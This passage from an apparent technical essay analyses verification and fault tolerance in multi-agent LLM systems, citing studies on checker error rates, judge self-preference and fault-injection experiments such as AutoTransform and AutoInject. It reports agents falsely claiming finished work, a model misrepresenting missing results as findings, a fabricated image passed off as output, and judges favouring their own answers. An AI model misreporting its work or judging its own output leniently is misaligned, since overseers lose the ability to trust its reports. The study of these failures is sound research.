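A job fails if at least one part contains a surviving error. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances for the separate parts, which is np without a checker and np(1 − d) with one. Dividing by p gives the bounds on A, which are n and n(1 − d). If the parts are independent, the exact chances of failure are 1 − (1 − p)^n and 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n. For ten parts with p = 10% and d = 80%, these are 65% and 18%, so A is 6.5 without a checker and 1.8 with one, compared with bounds of 10 and 2.

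Banu assumes the parts are independent, but only the exact expressions need that assumption. The bounds hold without it because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. If the agents' errors always occurred together, A would be 1 even without a checker, since the whole job would fail exactly as often as one part.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes every detected error gets corrected. In practice the coordinator asks for another attempt, which may also be wrong, and it sometimes sends back a correct output that the checker wrongly rejected. When both effects are included, the example job contains an error 21% of the time instead of 18%, which makes A about 2.06, just over the supposed limit of 2. If the errors are persistent and the coordinator allows five attempts, 7.0% of accepted parts are wrong, a finished ten-part job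 contains an error 51% of the time, and A is 5.1. The bound holds if the checker corrects every error it finds or passes it to somebody who can.

The denominator of A is one agent's chance of failing on one part, not on the whole job. A single agent that did all ten parts itself, with the same 10% chance of error on each, would also fail 65% of the time. The limit of n therefore reflects the length of the job and isn't evidence that dividing work among agents makes it less reliable.

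For the same reason, measured amplification factors can't test the bound directly, since they usually compare a team with a single agent doing the whole task. Banu cites a measured factor of 17.2 for teams without a checker and cautions against treating it as a value of A. If three agents each handled one part, the bound would limit A to 3.

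## How often AI checkers miss wrong outputs

The example checker in the calculations so far accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones. Real checkers' error rates vary widely and depend most on the checker's evidence, which can come from running something, comparing the output with a reference, or just reading the output.

### Running something

A checker can run a test, validate a file's format or query the application that the agent was supposed to change, but such a check covers only what its author thought of. A schema check, which compares an output's structure with a specification, can confirm that an invoice has a numeric total and a valid date, but it would accept a total of £18,400 when the correct figure is £14,800. Similarly, a checker that queries a calendar can see what it contains but still has to know what it should contain. StateAct's final check let wrong values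 through for this reason.

A new job rarely comes with a ready-made test, so the coordinator has to write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such tests. Each model received a task's instructions and environment and wrote a program that had to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks.

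GPT-6 Astra, the best of 19 models tested in the same set-up, rejected 94.6% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the right ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.4% of the wrong solutions, since that figure may include programs that crashed, which got no credit whether the solution was right or wrong. All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. On average, they accepted 79% of right solutions for tasks that involved calling the correct tools, 40% for changing code, and 28% for changing the state of an application, which is what the consultancy's agents mostly do.

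Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless look-up off its list of permitted tools, so its program rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tried the program only on a solution without that look-up, and even that test had failed because the model had no test runs left. It submitted the program anyway.

In the records of nine models, such reject-everything programs produced between 88% and 96% of all false rejections. Retrying doesn't help on these tasks because the program rejects every attempt, whereas a second attempt would usually pass a checker that rejected a third of right outputs at random. These programs also raise the measured rejection rate for wrong outputs, because they reject all of them. If they caused nine tenths of GPT-6 Astra's false rejections, they would cover about 29% of the tasks,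 and on the remaining tasks the model's programs would reject about 5% of right solutions and accept up to 8% of wrong ones.

The coordinator can detect a program that rejects every solution by running it on one solution known to be correct. In a retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange in the test environment to see the correct result, and its program accepted all nine correct solutions. In a different set-up, the same model relied on an exchange it had never managed to run, and its program accepted none of the correct solutions.

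Tests that come with established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because the original tests were defective. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Comparing with a reference

A reference is a record that the checker trusts, such as the signed contract or the client's address list. Comparing the output with the record reveals any conflict between them, but not errors that the record doesn't cover or also contains. The checker may also mistake a gap in the record for an error in the output.

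*HALLMARK* (2026) measured this for software that searches databases of published work to detect invented citations. Language models allowed five look-ups caught 97% to 99% of the fake entries but also flagged 43% to 48% of the real ones. A cautious rule-based program caught 82% of the fake entries and flagged 5% of the real ones, almost the same rates as the example checker. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as any one database had no match, although no database is complete. A checker may also treat a failed connection as "no record found". The fault lay in how the system used the look-ups, not in the language model. The program bibtex-updater avoids much of the problem by checking whether the databases agree that an entry is absent and whether any record contradicts it.

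When errors are rare, even a moderate false-reject rate means that most rejections are mistaken. If 2% of citations are fake, about one in six to ten flags from the most precise models in *HALLMARK* would be correct, and about one in 35 to 39 from the least precise. If a coordinator ordered a retry after every flag, most retries would redo correct work.

### Judging by reading

A checker that only reads has the output and perhaps a record of how the agent produced it. It can detect a missing section, a contradiction or a rude sentence. It can't verify that a refund reached the customer, because the text is the same whether or not it did.

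In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested such a checker on simulated retail customer service, where a hidden program inspects the shop's database to decide whether the agent succeeded. The checker used the same language model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). The share of all runs that were wrong but accepted fell from 57% to 21%. Still, about 40% of the runs it accepted were wrong, because the agents failed so often.

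In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined a harder group of failures, in which the agent said it had finished but the database showed it had not. These "false successes" made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Advani asked five language models to distinguish them from real successes. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 under any of five prompts, even with the full task specification, because the models took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

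The models in that test, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better. The comparison with the retail checker of Zhang and colleagues is also uneven, because their failed runs could include some in which the agent reported that it had failed, and those are easy to spot.

AI checkers also miss wrong answers in mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, a language model grading answers to the MATH-500 problem set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised grading model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, so these may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

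The last column below applies these rates to agents that are wrong 10% of the time. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods.

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Accepted outputs that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test programs written by GPT-6 Astra | up to 5% | up to 33% | 0.9% |
| Language models with database look-ups | 1–3% | 43–48% | 0.2–0.6% |
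| Rule-based citation program | 18% | 5% | 2.1% |
| Language model reading a retail conversation | 39% | 17% | 5.0% |
| Language model grading mathematics | 34% | 16% | 4.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, on corrupted answers | 2% | 39% | 0.4% |

Checkers that just read the outputs cut the share of wrong ones by only about half. The checkers with very low false-accept rates all reject at least a third of correct outputs, so they suit jobs where retrying is easy and a wrong result is serious.

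### Verification failures in whole systems

These tests isolate the checker, while *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines complete multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy, MAST, covers seven systems, including Magentic-One and two simulated software companies, MetaGPT and ChatDev. Six experts studied traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. A language model that agreed with the experts 94% of the time helped extend the labelling to 1,642 traces.

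Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for 9.1%. These are shares of all the failures found, not false-accept rates, which would require knowing how many wrong outputs the checkers examined. They probably understate how often checkers contributed to failures. If an agent ignores its instructions and the error reaches the final result, the failure can be classified in MAST as a failure to follow instructions, even though every later check also missed the error.

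Many of the checks were superficial, such as confirming that a program compiled. Adding a check of the finished product against the job's overall objective gave a 15.6% improvement. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, notes that MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have explicit verifiers, had fewer failures than the other systems, although they also differ in other ways.

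MAST mostly describes agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that act for different people and hold private data. It lists four verification failures: nobody rechecks a claim, an agent relies on corroboration that nobody checked, an agent detects a problem but no action follows, and an agent has the evidence but doesn't draw the conclusion. Better detection would not fix the third failure, so ordinary software should block the release of any output with an unresolved objection.

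### Judges that resemble the workers

A coordinator often runs on the same language model as its sub-agents, or on a close relative. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this makes it a lenient judge. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward two models for both being good. Their starting point was:

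similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The final measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

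Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Similarity and marks were still correlated after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If the free-text answers were about as accurate, the judge accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's. These minimums assume that the judge accepted every right answer.

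More recent studies also found that AI judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and it favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the bias, and neither did hiding who wrote each answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference among models judging text about images, with and without a reference answer.

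Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it, as Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so choosing a judge from another company removes only part of the overlap in mistakes.

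The research group Epoch AI tested six current models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This could happen without favouritism, because a model that rates crowded charts as good will both produce them and approve them.

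In an earlier round of the same project, one misunderstanding affected both the work and its review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with too small an output limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

Judge and worker can also share a lack of skill. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them. Its developers set its threshold so that it matched human judges on earlier models, with an acceptance rate of about 3%, then applied it to two newer ones:

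| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Inspecting a 3D model properly requires operating the design software, which the workers found difficult. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not come from its 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to discover this. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge accepted were below standard. Because few of the projects were good, a false-accept rate of about 12% would be enough to produce that result.

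### Why average accuracy overstates protection

Suppose the consultancy sends 1,000 invoices, 200 of them to clients with unusual contracts. Both the agents and the checker are more likely to misread those contracts. The checker also rejects 5% of the correct invoices.

| Invoices | Number | Wrong | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 20 | 1 |
| Unusual contract | 200 | 80 | 40 |
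| All | 1,000 | 100 | 41 |

The checker gives the right verdict on 914 of the 1,000 invoices, so its accuracy is 91.4%. But it accepts 41% of the wrong invoices, and a checker that accepted everything would be 90% accurate. Accuracy mostly reflects how the checker treats correct invoices, because there are nine times as many of them as wrong ones.

Measuring the false-accept rate directly can give a misleading result if the test errors are distributed differently from the agents' real errors. The checker misses 5% of errors on routine invoices and 50% on unusual ones, and the agents make 80% of their errors on the unusual ones. A tester who planted errors evenly across all 1,000 invoices would therefore find a false-accept rate of 14%, about a third of the true rate.

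Real checkers get worse on difficult material. *Checking the Checkers* reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. But Advani found that false successes were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. A designer therefore has to measure the false-accept rate separately for each kind of job.

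### When checking is easier than doing

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and proofs are the extreme case. The calendar agent may have to search for a long time to find a two-hour slot that suits eight people, but a checker needs only eight look-ups to confirm that everyone is free.

This advantage depends on what the checker has to judge. Confirming one proposed slot is easy, but Yin and colleagues point out that writing a general test can be harder than doing the job once, because the test has to accept every valid solution while an agent needs to find only one. Models were best at writing tests for tool calls, where correct solutions vary little. The designer can reduce the variation in other tasks by fixing the form of the output in advance.

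Access to the facts also helps. In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, a simulated customer could check directly whether the service worked, and only 3% of failures were false successes. The telecom tasks may differ from the airline and retail ones in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

A checker doesn't have to be a powerful model, either. Advani trained simple statistical classifiers on runs with known outcomes. On customer service tasks outside the training data, the classifiers scored 0.83 on the scale where no language model exceeded 0.65. When each method could send the same number of runs to a human reviewer, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language model. However, they need labelled examples from the same kind of work, which a new system doesn't have.

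A checker with imperfect judgement can still improve the work. The Center for AI Safety gave each worker on the Remote Labor Index an independent critic that opened the files and compared them with the client's brief. The worker revised until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. This produced better results, even though an AI judge scored work too leniently to replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it was useful for comparing agents, though not for deciding whether an agent was good enough.

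Even the retail checker that read only eight messages may be worth having, since it cost less than a cent per run. Out of every 100 runs, it stopped about 36 wrong results and withheld about 7 right ones. If a withheld result is worth nothing, the checker saves money when a wrong result costs more than three cents plus about a fifth of what a right one is worth.

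## Experiments with faulty agents around a central node

If a competent checker examines every output, a faulty sub-agent should do limited harm, much less than a fault in the component that decides. Four groups of researchers have tested parts of this prediction by putting faulty or weak agents into working teams and varying their positions. None of the teams closely resembles the consultancy's, in which no specialist can do another's work.

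### One faulty worker

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three layouts, using two existing multi-agent systems for each. In a linear layout, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat layout, the agents talk as equals. In a hierarchical layout, a higher agent oversees several others. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did four kinds of task: writing 164 short programs, answering 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translating 100 ambiguous sentences, and comparing 80 pairs of chatbot answers.

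The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, in one of two ways. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before they reach the others, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines of every message. The other agents did not know about the fault.

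| Average score out of 100 | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The hierarchical teams lost the least performance in every comparison, including those with Llama 3.1 70B. But the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the agent that produced the final result.

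Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher agent that sees several answers to the same sub-task. In the debate system MAD, for example, two debaters answer one question and a judge decides between them. This is the f + 1 arrangement, with two copies to handle one fault, and it relies on the judge to recognise the better answer. The consultancy's coordinator sees only one invoice, so the 5.5-point loss does not predict how app-specialised agents would perform.

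The layout also explains less than the averages suggest. When AutoInject altered programs written by teams running on GPT-3.5, the hierarchical AgentVerse fell from 72.6 to 49.4 and the linear MetaGPT from 50.0 to 26.8, so both lost 23.2 points. On the other three tasks, the linear and flat layouts were each tested with only one system, because the second system of each type could only write programs.

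The damage also depended on which errors the team could check for. Self-collaboration, a linear team of three agents, runs its programs through an outside compiler. Injected syntax errors, which stop a program from running, lowered its score only from 76.2 to 75.6. Errors that let the program run but made it do the wrong thing lowered the score to 40.9.

Obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. With a fifth of the messages altered, raising the share of bad lines in each altered message from 40% to 60% improved the programming scores of three systems, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. However, all six systems could accept faulty code if it carried a comment saying that the bug had already been fixed. An honest agent can mislead a checker that only reads in the same way. For example, a spreadsheet agent may sincerely report that it has checked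 the total when the total is wrong.

Huang and colleagues then added an Inspector, an agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds, in effect putting a central checker into a linear team. With a coder that AutoTransform had made faulty, Self-collaboration scored 43.3 without the Inspector and 74.4 with it. Instructing the existing agents to challenge the messages they received raised the score to 70.7, and doing both raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. So a linear team can withstand a faulty worker if a sound agent checks the work. The researchers never tested a faulty Inspector, which could introduce errors of its own because it rewrites messages rather than just rejecting them.

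### A faulty planner or critic

In a smaller set of runs, Huang and colleagues placed the faults closer to the centre. They used AgentVerse, which includes a solver, a critic and a planner. The critic is the checker, and the planner does part of a coordinator's job by setting the team's approach. They made the solver faulty, then added a second faulty agent, and scored the team on the 50 arithmetic questions.

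| Faulty agents | Right answers, AutoInject | Right answers, AutoTransform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 28% |
| Solver | 20% | 16% |
| Solver and critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and planner | 12% | 2% |

Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so under AutoInject the scores of the team with a faulty critic and the team with a faulty planner differ by one question. Under AutoTransform they differ by six questions, and the team with a faulty planner got only one right. This fits the example of the consultancy's coordinator misreading the contract and every agent faithfully carrying out the wrong instructions.

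However, the runs don't isolate the effect of an agent's role. Each of the last two rows has two faulty agents instead of one, and no run has two faulty workers for comparison. Part of the extra loss may come from the second faulty agent.

Two other teams allow a comparison of single faults on the programming problems. Camel, a pair in which one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out, scored 29.3 with a faulty worker and 25.3 with a faulty instructor. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. As expected, scores were lower with the faulty instructor and the faulty product manager, but the gaps amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164. Huang and colleagues describe this comparison as using AutoTransform, but the scores for the faulty worker and the faulty engineer match those they report elsewhere for AutoInject, so the comparison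 may mix the two methods.

They also compared a star of four agents, with one leader and three workers, with a group of four agents that all exchange answers. On the arithmetic questions, the star's correct answers fell from 18 to 15 under AutoTransform and to 14 under AutoInject. The fully connected group's fell from 14 to 10 and 8, respectively. The star did better throughout, but the researchers don't report whether the faulty agent was the leader or a worker, which a designer of a central system needs to know.

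### Six weak agents and one strong one

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* tested groups of seven agents, which often withstood six "malicious" members. In its star layout, six outer agents exchange messages only with the agent at the centre. The six agents labelled malicious ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the remaining agent, and none of them tried to mislead the others.

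Six of the seven agents were weak in both versions of the star. The versions differed only in whether the strong agent or a weak one sat at the centre.

The researchers used ten school mathematics questions and ten from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. For both sets, they picked questions on which the strong model did well and the weak one did badly.

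| Questions | Strong agent's position | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | centre | 34% | 94% | 90% |
| Safety | edge | 23% | 34% | 10% |
| Mathematics | centre | 64% | 87% | 90% |
| Mathematics | edge | 71% | 74% | 80% |

On the safety questions, the group's score depended almost entirely on the position of the one good agent. At the centre, it could persuade all six others. At the edge, it could speak only to the weak agent in the centre, which also heard from five other weak agents. Each row covers only ten questions, so the gap between 90% and 10% is eight questions, which is unlikely to be chance, while the gap between 90% and 80% in mathematics is a single question and could be.

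The effect was smaller in mathematics partly because the weak agents were often right. With the strong agent at the centre, 45 of the 70 starting answers were correct. At most ten of those came from the strong agent, so the six weak agents got at least 35 of their 60 right.

The groups could exceed the classical limit of f < n/3 without refuting the theorem behind it, because the theorem concerns the worst possible behaviour and these faulty agents were far from that. They answered honestly, were right more than half the time, told every other agent the same thing and changed their answers when they saw a better argument. Counting six such agents as f = 6 overstates the number of Byzantine faults, which may well have been zero in these runs if the term is limited to equivocation, meaning telling different agents different things. The researchers also selected the questions for a gap between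 two models, so the results can't show how often a group would succeed on ordinary work.

### Who hears the strong agent

The same researchers propose a protocol that gives more influence to agents with more confidence in their answers. It has three steps:

1. Each agent answers, and a probe assigns the answer a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with those of its neighbours and adopts the answer of a neighbour with a higher score.
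3. The system groups matching answers and picks the one with the highest average confidence. If there is a tie, the answer with more supporters wins.

The simple version of the probe asks the model to state its confidence. The better version reads the model's internal activity as the model writes its answer. It averages the readings over the whole answer, compresses them to 256 numbers and feeds them to a small classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong. In testing, the classifier correctly judged about 84% to 85% of mathematics answers and 93% to 95% of safety answers. This method needs access to a model's internals, so the strong agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the weak ones on Llama 3 8B, with a new set of ten questions for each subject. At the start, one agent in seven had the right answer.

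With the strong agent at the centre of the star, all seven agents ended up right. With the strong agent at the edge, only 29% did. The second figure is exactly two agents out of seven, and it follows from who can hear whom. All the weak agents hear a strong centre, find that its confidence exceeds theirs and adopt its answer. If the strong agent sits at the edge, only the centre hears it. The centre adopts its answer, but the other five agents have compared themselves with the centre's original answer, which was wrong, so they stay wrong. In general, when the strong agent has the highest score and agents adopt answers only once:

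share of agents right at the end = (1 + number of agents that hear the strong one) / n

For a star of 15 agents with the strong one at the edge, this gives 2/15, or 13%, which is what the researchers measured. The results for the other seven-agent layouts also fit. A chain gave 43%, which corresponds to a strong agent with two neighbours, and trees gave 57%, which corresponds to three.

The fall from 100% to 29% is weak evidence about the quality of a central decision, because one of the two agents that ended up right was the centre, and in a central design only the centre's answer counts. The group's answer was also right on all ten questions in every layout, because the third step compares the confidence of all seven agents, regardless of their position. That step is itself a central decider outside the star, and the experiment never makes it fail.

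A second round of comparisons would have spread the right answer from the centre to the remaining five agents, provided the centre also passed on the answer's score. A truly malicious centre could refuse to adopt the answer, or adopt it and tell the others something else.

The protocol also depends on confidence tracking correctness. When the GPT agents stated their own confidence on the safety questions, the group answered only 30% of them correctly with the strong agent at the centre and 20% with it at the edge. In the edge version, the share of agents that were right fell from 17% to 4% during the exchange. This may be partly because the prompt had agents rate how appropriate it would be to answer the question, not how likely the answer was to be correct. An agent trying to mislead the group could state a confidence of 1.00 and win the comparisons. The internal probe is harder to fool,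 but someone has to run each model and report the probe's readings honestly. The protocol works for honest agents of unequal ability, which is useful but much weaker than Byzantine fault tolerance.

### What an amplification of 17.2 measures

The factor of 17.2 that Banu cites for teams without a checker comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They put no faults into their teams. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations.

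In an "independent" team, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a "centralized" team, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents and cross-checks their work over up to five rounds. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones.

It would be natural to read this as 17 times as many failures, but that is arithmetically impossible here. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and a team that failed on every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The published factor is an estimate of how much extra computation failures of coordination cause, which Kim and colleagues derive from the tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in records of each run. They put the ratio of task failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower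 values:

| System | Trace-based factor | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate among peers | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Centralized team | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Central team with links between peers | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

By this measure, central coordination brought a team's failure rate back down to about that of a single agent, and peers who debated without a centre did slightly better. This benefit is much smaller than the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

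Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from the properties of the model, the task and the team. The amplification factor had no significant effect alone (p = 0.66, against the usual cut-off of 0.05) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.02), but was not among the three results that remained so after a correction for testing 19 terms at once. The regression was unlikely to settle whether the factor affects success, because each layout has one fixed value of the factor for all six benchmarks. This makes it hard to separate the factor's effect from the effects of the layouts' other differences.

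The kinds of error in the same runs give better support for a central checker. Agents in centralized teams left out facts established in earlier steps at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. Contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1% in centralized teams and 16.8% in independent ones. An orchestrator that sees all the parts is well placed to notice both omissions and contradictions.

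Reducing these errors did not reliably increase the number of finished tasks, because coordination uses part of a fixed computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate enquiries, centralized teams succeeded on 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for single agents. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the teams succeeded on 28% and single agents on 57%.

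### The agent that writes the final answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, tested newer models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) in a chain of three agents. The first agent's answer contains a planted error. The second agent reviews that answer. The third, the synthesiser, receives the task, the answer and the review, and writes the final version. They ran twelve arrangements of the models on 1,067 tasks from three benchmarks, for a total of 12,804 runs.

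The agents here form a chain, not a star, but the synthesiser faces the same decision as a coordinator when an evaluator objects to a sub-agent's work. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, Shehata and Li kept Gemini as the first agent and Claude as the reviewer and changed only the synthesiser. The reviewer caught the error in at least 98% of runs with either synthesiser, but the error still reached the final answer in 91.7% of runs when Gemini was the synthesiser and 23.9% when Claude was. Shehata and Li conclude that the synthesiser determines the result, regardless of the team's average quality.

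The reasoning behind this is simple probability:

chance the error survives = (chance the reviewer catches it) × (chance the synthesiser ignores the correction) + (chance the reviewer misses it) × (chance the synthesiser keeps it)

As the reviewer's detection rate approaches 100%, the second product approaches zero, and the error's survival rate approaches the rate at which the synthesiser ignores corrections. In one arrangement, with GPT-5.4 in the first two positions and Gemini in the last, the reviewer caught every error, but 60.9% of them survived. This is another example of von Neumann's point about the last component. It also means that a separate evaluator adds little to the consultancy's system if the coordinator can overrule it.

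Yet the synthesiser doesn't determine the result alone. Gemini was the first agent in all four of these arrangements on GAIA, and the figures are the share of runs in which the planted error survived:

| Reviewer | Gemini as synthesiser | Claude as synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude | 91.7% | 23.9% |

The error usually disappeared only when Claude was both the reviewer and the synthesiser. Replacing Claude as reviewer did nearly as much damage as replacing it as synthesiser. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern, though less sharply for software repair, where the error's survival rate was 25.0% with Claude in both roles, 54.2% with Gemini as the reviewer and 73.0% with Gemini as the synthesiser.

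The figures are reported with decimals, but the scoring behind them was rough. Shehata and Li filtered out apparent refusals, then counted a run as a failure if the planted marker appeared in the final text, so an answer that mentioned the marker to reject it might count as a failure. They scored the reviews by searching for keywords.

Shehata and Li's broader "law", that adding agents to a team of related models drives the error rate towards 100%, doesn't follow from the data, because every run had three agents. The derivation also relies on a multiplier of about 2, which seems to come from entering the wrong figure. The formula should use the chance that the synthesiser ignores a correction once the reviewer has made one, but Shehata and Li insert the share of all runs in which this happened. In the all-Gemini team on one benchmark, the reviewer caught 51.5% of the errors and the synthesiser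 kept every error, caught or not. With the correct input, the formula gives 0.515 × 1 + 0.485 × 1 = 100%, the observed rate, with no multiplier.

### When the workers matter more

One result appears to contradict the idea that the central node is important. Kim and colleagues gave web research questions to centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
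|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

In all three model families, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents. The margins were only two to five questions in a hundred, and the first kind of team had three strong agents while the second had one. Still, a designer who expected the orchestrator to matter most would have predicted the opposite. For the OpenAI and Google models, a weak orchestrator lowered scores by 13 to 14 points relative to an all-strong team, and weak sub-agents lowered them by 15 to 19.

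The results are compatible because the teams lacked different things. In web research, the hard part is finding the right page, and if no sub-agent finds it, even an excellent orchestrator has nothing correct to accept. In Shehata and Li's chain, a correction was available in nearly every run with Claude as the reviewer, so the outcome depended on whether it was used. In the star with six weak agents, one good answer existed from the start, and the outcome depended on whether it reached the other agents.

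The agents at the edge therefore largely determine whether a right answer exists, and the central node largely determines whether the system outputs that answer or a wrong one. This matches the earlier division, in which faulty sub-agents threaten liveness and a faulty checker threatens safety.

The success rates that Huang, Kim and their colleagues report can't confirm that division directly, because a missing answer and a wrong answer both count as the same failure. The consultancy would learn more by making each of the four sub-agents faulty in turn, then the coordinator alone, and recording separately how often a wrong invoice went out and how often no invoice did.

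## What happens when the checker fails, and what it takes to replicate it

If the consultancy's coordinator crashes, nothing goes out until something else takes over. If it keeps running but judges wrongly, a wrong invoice can go out, and a standby doesn't help because nothing signals that it is needed. Protecting against wrong judgement requires more checkers and a component that counts their votes.

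### A standby for a crashed coordinator

Restarting the whole job after a crash would throw away finished work. In PANDA's star layout, which Laws and Nita-Rotaru designed, the orchestrator keeps a record of the plan, the completed subtasks, their outputs and the subtasks still running. As the job progresses, it can copy this record to one or more peers, such as the agent that received the user's request. A peer watches for a crash and, if one occurs, starts a replacement orchestrator from the latest copy. If the consultancy's coordinator crashed after accepting the invoice, the replacement would only have to order the covering letter.

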